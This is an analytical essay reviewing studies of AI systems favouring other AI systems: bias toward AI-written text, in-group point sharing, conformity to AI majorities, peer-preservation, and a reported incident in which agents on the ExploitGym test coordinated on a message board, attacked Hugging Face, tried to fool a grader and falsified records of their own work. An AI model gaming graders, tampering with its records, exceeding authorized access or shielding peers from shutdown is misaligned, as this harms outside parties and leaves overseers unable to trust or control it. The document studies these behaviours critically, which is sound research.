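The human comparison is the weakest part of the study. Only six human assistants judged each kind of item, and they could say they had no preference. In an earlier version of the paper, *AI-AI Bias* (2024), people chose GPT-4's abstract 167 times and the human one 88 times, and had no preference 24 times. *AI-AI Bias* reported this as 60% for GPT-4, but leaving out the ties gives 65%. That is closer to the models' figures, which also leave out cases with no clear choice. *AI-AI Bias* called the result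 for papers inconclusive, partly because an abstract is a sample of how the whole paper is written. For products, the gap between people and models is too large for ties to explain.

Another problem with the film comparison is that the models wrote their summaries from only a title and a year, so the two summaries may not have contained the same facts.

Many models also tend to choose whichever option comes first, so Laurito and colleagues showed each pair in both orders. This stops the tendency from favouring either human or AI text, but the tendency can still hide a preference. If a model picks the first description 80% of the time regardless of who wrote it, and picks the AI description in 90% of the remaining cases, it picks the AI description only 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58% of the time overall. The models' preference for AI text may therefore be stronger than the rates in the table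 indicate.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) used the same data to check whether each model favoured its own writing. On products, models chose their own description over the human one 78.8% of the time, and another model's description 77.5%. Across all three kinds of item, the difference was 1.9 percentage points. Żatuchin then recalculated the difference for all 120 ways of matching the five choosers with the five writers, and 17 of them gave one at least as large, so it could easily be chance. The data would almost certainly have revealed a difference of five percentage points.

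The models seem to share a preference for GPT-4's product descriptions, which all five chose between 77% and 95% of the time. Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but his figures come from Laurito and colleagues' public data. The result may not hold for newer systems, since all five models date from 2024 or earlier.

Telling a model who wrote something can have the opposite effect. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and AI models judged how well passages matched a literary style, sometimes with the authorship labels swapped. Both favoured passages labelled as human-written, people by 13.7 percentage points and AI models by 34.3. The pattern was the same when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". If both results hold for the same assistant, it would be most likely to recommend a product whose advertisement was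 written by an AI but credited to a human.

### How agents divide points

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested how agents share things, using a task that the psychologist Henri Tajfel introduced around 1970. Tajfel grouped people by trivial differences, such as which of two abstract painters they preferred, and found that they still gave more to their own group.

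Wang and colleagues divided 64 agents based on language models into two groups. Each agent split points between two others by choosing one of 13 options. In a simplified example, the first option might give 12 points to one recipient and none to the other, the seventh 6 to each, and the thirteenth none to the first recipient and 12 to the other. The task had three versions, which differed in how many points one recipient lost for each point the other gained. The recipients were two members of the agent's own group, two outsiders, or one of each.

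When both groups consisted of AI agents, the agents favoured their own group in all three versions. They weren't simply trying to make the total as large as possible, because then they would have chosen the same option whoever the recipients were.

When the researchers told the agents that the other group was human, the bias disappeared and the agents chose options near the middle. The agents treated human outsiders more fairly than machine outsiders, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they sided with other machines.

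Wang and colleagues also found that the bias can return when agents doubt that the others are human. They conclude that language models learn a general group bias from human writing, and that a separate norm of fairness toward people suppresses it only when a model believes it is dealing with a person.

The main weakness is that the task involved no real people and the points could not be exchanged for anything. An agent might also have recognized the task from a famous psychology experiment and given the answer the researchers seemed to want.

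In real work, an agent would often be unsure who is human, since it often can't tell whether a person or a program wrote an email it receives. But an agent can care about people even if its concern depends on whom it believes to be human. Someone who hangs up on what she takes to be a recorded voice may care about people a great deal. Any agent with a human-oriented goal has to act on its beliefs about who is a person. So the finding is stronger evidence about how reliably an agent would treat people fairly than about whether it cares about them.

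### Whose answers models believe

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to judge the length of a line after a group of actors had all given an obviously wrong answer. People agreed with the actors about 32% of the time. In a later experiment, people agreed 58% of the time when the actors belonged to their own group and 8% of the time when the actors belonged to another.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports a similar experiment on 12 downloadable, open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks covered line lengths, science questions and logic puzzles. Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, it got the question again in a fresh conversation, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The researchers scripted these answers and varied only the participants' labels. The table shows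 how often the models switched from their correct answer to the wrong one.

| Groups | No labels | Own group is wrong | Other group is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants and humans | 13.3% | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Blue and Green | 13.3% | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 13.3% | 16.4% | 6.9% |

Seven AI assistants persuaded the models more often than seven unlabelled participants did. Seven humans persuaded them slightly less often than the unlabelled participants' 13.3%, but that difference could easily be chance. Soffer and colleagues conclude that models favour an AI consensus without discounting a human one.

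The models showed the strongest favouritism when the groups were AI and humans, but it was only one percentage point stronger than their favouritism toward the Blue group, whose name meant nothing. Most of the favouritism therefore seems to come from belonging to any group at all. The models' treatment of outsiders varied much more. They heavily discounted answers from the Green group and from GPT models, but hardly discounted answers from people.

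Soffer and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. Developers train models to give weight to what people say, which may keep the models from applying the usual distrust of outsiders to human answers. Or the models may already treat unlabelled study participants as human, in which case the human label adds no information.

A model might also follow AI assistants because it expects them to do well on exam questions. Suppose a model is 75% sure the answer is B, the only alternative is C, and the group says C. If the model thinks the group is right 70% of the time, the probability of C becomes

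(0.25 × 0.7) / (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3) = 44%,

so it stays with B. If it thinks the group is right 80% of the time, the probability becomes 57% and it switches. A small difference in expected accuracy could therefore produce some of the favouritism toward AI without any loyalty. But it can't explain the results for Blue and Green, since a colour says nothing about accuracy.

In another version, one of the seven participants gave the correct answer. In Asch's experiments, a single dissenter cut agreement with the group from about 32% to 5.5%. For the models, a correct answer from an outsider instead raised the rate at which they followed their own group's wrong answer, from 16.7% to 21.4% averaged over the three kinds of groups. The increase was smallest when the outsider was human. Even so, Soffer and colleagues worry that if a human reviewer objects to a change that several AI reviewers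 have approved, an AI agent deciding what to do might become more likely to side with the AI reviewers.

Most of these effects disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning before answering. They then followed an unlabelled majority only 6.7% of the time, and whether the majority was AI or human no longer made a significant difference. The strongest current systems usually reason before they answer, so this is the main limit on what the experiment shows about them. But companies sometimes restrict reasoning to save money, and the bias could then return.

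Soffer and colleagues also looked at OpenAI's and Anthropic's published guidance on model behaviour, which explains at length how models should treat users. The guidance on other AI agents mostly covers whose instructions a model should follow, and doesn't say how much weight a model should give another agent's answer when they disagree. Nobody outside the companies can therefore tell whether the favouritism toward AI comes from training meant to shape how models treat other agents or is a by-product of something else. Soffer and colleagues suspect that training agents in teams could strengthen it, because such training rewards them for working together.

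### Protecting other models

Yujin Potter and colleagues report in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) that all eight leading models they tested sometimes disobeyed their instructions so that another model would not be shut down.

Critics have offered explanations for this behavior other than loyalty among machines. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) quotes John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai, who wasn't surprised, because models learn from human data and people tend to protect one another. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute thinks it more likely that the models are "just doing weird things" that researchers should try to understand better. Other critics suspect that the models realized they were in a simulation. Potter replied that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome and doesn't mean that the models have a motive to protect their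 peers.

According to Fortune (2026), the researchers think the models may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or something resembling AI solidarity. A model with a general aversion to harm should also protect a human colleague, while one that felt solidarity with machines should protect an AI colleague more than a human one.

A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, tested this by replacing the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose his job after a bad evaluation. The four models tested protected the human and the AI to a similar extent, which is evidence against a special loyalty to machines. The replication could confirm the direction of the original effect but not its size, so it might also have missed a modest difference between human and AI colleagues. Falsifying an evaluation is misbehavior in either case, even when the model does it to save someone's job.

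### Three explanations

Language models may prefer AI-written advertisements because the text is more familiar to them, meaning that they can predict its words more easily. Żatuchin cites a 2024 study by Wataoka and colleagues in which AI judges gave higher scores to more predictable text, regardless of who had written it. Models trained on similar data would find similar text predictable, so they could share a preference without identifying the text as machine-written.

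Models gave more weight to answers labeled as coming from AI assistants than to answers labeled as coming from humans. Familiarity can't explain this, because each answer was a single letter, equally predictable under either label.

The effects of group labels probably come from human group bias that models copied from their training data. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences that began with words such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which have only learned to predict text, clearly favoured their own group and disparaged others. So did some models further trained as assistants.

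A prompt can also define which group a model treats as its own. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and two other models human characters to play, with ages, occupations and interests. The models accepted wrong answers more often from participants whose characters resembled their own, and this favouritism largely disappeared when the researchers removed the character descriptions. A model playing a retired farmer might therefore side with participants playing other farmers, even if every participant was a machine.

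But most human writing about people and machines treats people as "us" and machines as "them". A model that copied this attitude would favour people, which may be why some models preferred passages with a human label. To favour AI instead, a model has to copy the human habit of group loyalty but treat AI as its own group. Developers make this easier by training assistants to describe themselves as AI, and Soffer and colleagues also told the models in their prompts that they were AI assistants.

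Training to be considerate toward people could explain why agents that shortchanged other AI agents shared points fairly with humans, and why models distrusted the Green group but not people. It also fits the advertisement results, because those prompts never told the models that a person had written one of the texts. A model that is considerate whenever it notices people can still put them at a disadvantage when it doesn't notice them.

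I'd put that more strongly if one experiment had tested all of this at once.

Researchers could write each description in both a human and an AI style, and show each version with a human label, an AI label or no label. Style should matter under every label if familiarity is the cause, while the label should matter in both styles if the cause is group bias or consideration for people. Żatuchin cites a related finding by Chen and colleagues that rewriting two answers in the same style reduced AI judges' preference for their own answers by a third to a half.

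### What the choices reveal about goals

A taste in writing, trust in a source and a way of dividing points are not final goals. An editor who likes short sentences doesn't necessarily want the people who write them to prosper. A father may trust a thermometer more than his son's claim to have a fever, but he cares about his son, not the thermometer. Dividing points is closer to a goal because the agent decides how others fare, but the agent gives up nothing by being fair.

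Under Armstrong's informal test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. A model whose final goal was to benefit machines should therefore favour them in most situations. The models in these experiments chose machine-written advertisements and gave slightly more weight to AI answers, but they also preferred passages with a human label, treated human outsiders more fairly than machine outsiders, and protected human and AI colleagues about equally. Some of this inconsistency may come from differences between the models tested, but the mixed results are still poor evidence for a goal of helping machines. An even split of worthless points is equally poor evidence that a model has a goal of helping people.

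Better evidence would come from long tasks in which treating people well lowers an agent's reward and nothing reminds it that people are involved. For example, an agent buying chemicals for a factory might find, deep in a supplier's report, that the cheapest option would pollute a village's water. Researchers could test whether the agent would pay extra to avoid this, and whether it would pay as much to avoid damaging another company's AI system.

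People could lose out even if no model had a goal about them. Laurito and colleagues expect that if companies use AI assistants to sort job applications or sales offers, people will have to pay for AI writing help to be considered fairly. At present, the disadvantage would come from writing without AI, not from being human, since anyone who uses the same model gets the same advantage. People would be disadvantaged for being human if only AI-run businesses had access to the best models and their agents then came to deal mostly with one another.

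## What groups of AI agents pursue when left to themselves

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found one another during a test and worked together for days. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, although no person had told them to. Their messages and reasoning are the fullest record so far of what a large group of capable agents does when nobody directs it. Simulated towns and a social network for AI agents provide weaker evidence.

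### A test that some agents couldn't pass

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a piece of text, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks are impossible by accident, because the flag can't be reached through that flaw.

Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass. On the evening of 8 July, one of them noticed that it could leave notes where other agents would see them, and it asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

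OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, and they reported their findings in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and counted about 1,200 agents on the message board. These agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

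Agents mostly used the board when they were stuck. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other (0.93/198 compared with 0.07/700).

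### What the agents were after

Almost all the agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read the record of their work and fail any agent that got its flag the wrong way. They started several large projects to fool this grader. Agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find records of earlier test runs, which might show how the grading worked.

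OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag and had no such grader, so the agents could have passed days earlier by handing in what they already had.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and most had several.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
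| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Computers or login details that the group could use | 66 |
| Seeing what was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The sorting model classified about 60 of the 100 as mainly trying to understand the grader, and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check these figures closely. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions. This difference matters little to the question of what the agents wanted, because understanding the grader and finding solutions are both ways to pass.

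One of the main organizers on the board, an agent called PHASEONE[big], hoped that Hugging Face's computers were connected to the ones running the test. It assigned other agents to look for a connection. They found none, and PHASEONE[big] then seems to have lost interest in the attack, though its record ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of time. An agent that valued the break-in only as a way to pass the test would lose interest at that point.

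Other agents seem to have drifted further from the test. OpenAI says that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access and login details for the group. One wrote in its reasoning that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". These agents may still have thought that more access would eventually help somebody pass, which would make access an instrumental goal. But if an agent collects useful things for long enough without asking what they are for, it becomes hard to tell whether it wants them for their own sake.

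### Help that earned no reward

The agents called one another "peers" and the group a "collective" or a "swarm". Finding the board excited them, and one reasoned, "We've found other agents!" They shared discoveries that could no longer help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents taking from the group without contributing. The agent that had started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and more time left.

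Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help others. An agent stopped running once it handed in its work, so it could never see how the grading went. A few agents therefore arranged for a message to reach the board after they had stopped. A mistake in setting this up could make the agent fail its task, and it would never learn what the message revealed. One agent called this "altruistic". Others agreed to shut down the program they were supposed to break into, to see whether an easier version would replace it. If none did, they would almost certainly fail.

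Many of these volunteers thought they had already failed. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its flag by the wrong route, because they expected the grader to disqualify it. A poisoned agent might think it has a 2% chance of passing, and that its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. By volunteering, it would give up 0.02 expected passes of its own and add 3 for the others, so it would only need to value another agent's pass at about 0.7% of its own. An agent with a 50% chance of passing would need to value it at about 17%. The sacrifices are therefore evidence that some agents gave weight to others, but that weight could have been tiny.

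The agents' reasoning fits this. One agent with a lot of time left hesitated when the others pressed it to sacrifice its run, then decided that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed. The agent that first proposed sending messages after a run ended removed its own device minutes before handing in its work, because it thought the risk to its task was too great.

OpenAI thinks the cooperation grew out of training. It trains some agents to work in teams using an official messaging tool, and in May an agent without that tool left a note asking whether anyone had a file it was missing. Others found such notes and replied. Sharing data this way became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model. This explains where the habit came from, but it doesn't settle whether helping other agents had become a final goal, since people's affections also have causes.

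### Where people came in

People rarely appeared in the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought of warning a person about the hacking or cheating. They found between three and six, none of which warned anyone. One thought that reporting exposed passwords wasn't its task. Another noted that it had no user to tell, and didn't look for another way to report what it had seen.

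At least a fifth of the agents were interested in tampering with the records of their own work, and about 7% managed to falsify small parts of them. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to deceive the automated grader, not people. They seldom reasoned about hiding from people. This is a little reassuring about hostility, but an agent that doesn't think about people also doesn't consider how its actions affect them.

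The agents knew that Hugging Face was off limits. One of them reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorized code on the company's computers until an agent on the board posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as permission. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack took off, more than 90% joined in.

A few agents refused. One recognized the activity as malicious and stayed out, and OpenAI quotes others that called it unethical and "walked away". Another kept using stolen login details but wouldn't delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because, in the investigators' paraphrase, it saw "huge ethical risks".

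In the oddest case, an agent found that it could send email from a computer the group had taken over. It considered writing politely to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it. The same agents were also breaking into a company's servers. Perhaps concern for people, learned from human writing and feedback, affected the agents when they pictured a person reading an email but not when they saw only a server. That would match the tests in which single models treated people fairly when told that people were involved.

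One reason for caution is that the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the material. They caught it making mistakes and worry that it described the agents too charitably. Another is that OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and limited how much of the agents' reasoning the investigators could quote word for word. One commenter on the report's LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, calls these terms extremely restrictive and wants neutral investigators to have editorial independence.

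### How groups of agents form conventions

The agents soon developed customs for using the board. They posted HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO to stop a plan, and GO to start one. When the list of messages grew too long, one agent made itself a mailbox and announced it, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later a different agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and others copied it. After one agent accidentally posted as another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages.

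Much simpler agents can also develop conventions. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents played a naming game. In each round, two agents each picked a name from the same list without seeing the other's choice. They gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own last few rounds and had no indication that it belonged to a larger group, but whole groups still settled on a single name.

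The groups also settled on some names more often than others, even where single agents had no preference at the start. This can happen if experience changes the agents' preferences. For example, if agents are equally likely to begin with A or B but give up B slightly more readily after a failed match, the group will drift toward A over many rounds. Testing one agent at a time wouldn't reveal this. Ashery and colleagues also found that a small minority that always used a different name could get the whole group to switch.

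These conventions are about machine matters, but they serve other goals. In the naming game, the researchers set the goal by rewarding matching. On OpenAI's board, most of the customs came from human offices. Agents had owners, deadlines and teams, and they congratulated one another and apologized for mistakes. Only words like "poisoned" took on a meaning an outsider would need explained, and "poisoned" referred to the test.

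The experiment is better evidence that a group can acquire a disposition its members lack. If agents can drift toward a name that none of them preferred, they could also drift toward a rule about people that none of them would have chosen, such as not keeping people informed.

### Simulated towns

Emergence AI, a company that sells AI agents to businesses, gave agents more to do in *Emergence World*. It built five copies of a simulated town with libraries, homes and a town hall, and ten agents lived in each copy for up to 15 days. Every town had the same roles, such as scientist, engineer and conflict mediator, and the agents had to earn energy to survive. The rules forbade theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the agents had tools for punching, intimidating and setting fires. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth used a mix of all four models.

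| Model | Recorded crimes | What happened to the ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All survived |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | All survived |
| Mixed | 352 | Seven died |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | The town ended after about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All died within seven days |

Angelo (2026), in Fortune, singled out Claude as the safest model and Grok as the one that went extinct. But the Grok and Gemini towns had nearly the same crime rate, about 46 crimes a day. The Grok town had fewer crimes in total because it didn't last. The GPT-5-mini agents obeyed the rules and died because they didn't do what they needed to survive. Survival is supposed to be useful for almost any goal, so their deaths are probably better evidence of how well the model planned than of its goals.

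The Claude town was peaceful, with very little argument. The agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. But when Claude agents lived with other models, they committed crimes, including theft and intimidation. Emergence AI suggests that they learned bad norms from the other models. They may also have been responding to a more dangerous town. Either way, how a model behaves among its own copies is a poor guide to how it behaves among other models.

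The towns had no human residents, but one agent, Mira, took an interest in the people running the experiment. She posted messages on a billboard to test whether she could change what they thought. This is closer to the curiosity that Schmidhuber expects of machines than to concern for people. But it is weak evidence for either, because Mira was only one character in a simulation and her model had been trained on many stories about simulations.

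Emergence AI's figures need independent checking. The company says it ran each town several times with similar overall results, but the figures come from one run it considers representative, and it makes no causal claims about the models. Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* points out that the experiment doesn't seem to define a crime, and Pajiba's *In an AI Simulation Cage Match, Can There Be a Winner* notes that the study hasn't been peer reviewed. Emergence AI also concludes that AI systems need formally verified safety software, and as a seller of AI systems, it might have commercial reasons to favor that conclusion.

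### What agents posted on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a discussion site where AI agents post and people are supposed only to watch. Within days, agents seemed to be founding a religion, debating whether they were conscious and complaining about humanity. Screenshots spread widely, and some readers took them as a sign that machines had begun a social life of their own.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (David Holtz, 2026) analysed Moltbook's first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents wrote about 14,000 posts and 115,000 comments. The agents rarely conversed. More than 93% of comments got no reply, and about a third of all messages were exact copies of a few templates. Of the messages that weren't copies, 68% contained language about identity. The phrase "my human" appeared in about 9% of messages.

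So people remained a regular topic even on a site meant for machines. This is weak evidence against the idea that agents lose interest in people as soon as they have other agents to talk to. An agent may mention its human because its instructions refer to that person often, rather than out of interest.

It is also unclear how much of this the agents wrote unprompted. In February 2026 the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, roughly 88 each, and that the site had no way to check whether an agent or a person had written a post. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to distinguish agents from people. Agents on the site typically wake at regular intervals to read and post, so irregular gaps suggest a person stepped in. Li traced six of the most famous episodes to the accounts that started them and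 found none that was clearly an agent acting alone. Three of the accounts had irregular timing, one was mixed, and two had posted too little to judge.

Even a post with perfectly regular timing isn't spontaneous in any strong sense. A person chose the agent's personality, sent it to the site and set it to post. Language models were also trained on many stories about what robots would say in private, and being on Moltbook prompted them to write similar ones.

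### A domain of their own, or tasks and stories in company

These cases have two possible interpretations, which lead to different predictions. The agents may be starting to form a machine-only domain, in which they care about one another's success, shared access and the group itself. Or they may be pursuing the tasks people gave them while imitating the teamwork, slogans and drama found in human writing.

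| Question | If a machine-only domain is forming | If agents are playing out tasks and human text |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents join the group? | Those with and without problems of their own | Mostly those that need help with a task |
| What happens when the group can't help with the task? | They keep working for the group | They lose interest |
| What do different instructions change? | Very little | A great deal |
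| What do they talk about in a new setting? | The same machine matters | Whatever the setting suggests |

Most of the evidence favours tasks and human text as explanations. Agents with unsolved tasks dominated OpenAI's board. Agents talked about grading there, about crime and voting in the simulated towns, and about identity on Moltbook. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model breaks into computer systems while taking ExploitGym, and found that the normal instructions and software around ChatGPT could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. If the agents firmly held a goal of gaining power for machines, their behaviour shouldn't depend so much on the surrounding instructions and software. They could have been hiding such a goal, but that seems unlikely given how openly they reasoned about cheating.

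The unrewarded help is harder to explain this way. An agent that cares only about its own task has no reason to send a message that will arrive after it has stopped running. An agent that sends one could be acting like a loyal comrade in a story, or following a habit from team training. But a habit of helping other agents, even to the helper's disadvantage, is a small part of what the machine-only reading predicts. The two readings may also describe stages of one process. Kokotajlo suggests that agents might come to value whatever usually goes with reward. If training keeps rewarding agents that share data and gather access, they could come to value sharing data and gathering access for their own sake.

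The best way to tell these readings apart would be to observe agents with nothing left to gain. Researchers could tell an agent that it had already passed, leave it running, and see whether it kept working for the others. They could also have a person and another agent post the same request for help on the board. An agent that had simply learned to be helpful should help both. Helping only the other agent would be much better evidence of a machine-only domain than anything in the July transcripts.

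### Whether the agents went rogue

People have described the same facts very differently. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra calls the attack "absolutely wild" and a major warning shot. A reader commenting on the article suggests more simply that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the grader were useful ways to do that. OpenAI's technical report gives a similar explanation. It describes reward hacking, an old problem in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted, and says that impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents made it worse. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* objects that the company wrongly treats the problem as "mostly prosaic".

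"Rogue" is a good description of how the agents treated their limits but a poor one of their goals. They were told to use only one flaw in one program, and they attacked an unrelated company, but most were still trying to pass the test that OpenAI had set. People had also switched off many of the usual safeguards, given some agents enormous amounts of time, and set tasks that nobody could complete.

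Agents with a machine-only goal can still harm people. OpenAI assigned agents such a goal, passing ExploitGym, and in pursuing it they harmed people who happened to have something useful.

OpenAI is now training its models to recognize broken tasks and stop safely, and rewarding them for it. If agents look for message boards only to complete their tasks, they should have much less reason to do so when they can get credit for reporting that a task is impossible. If they still build boards and help whoever they find there, the task would no longer explain this behavior.
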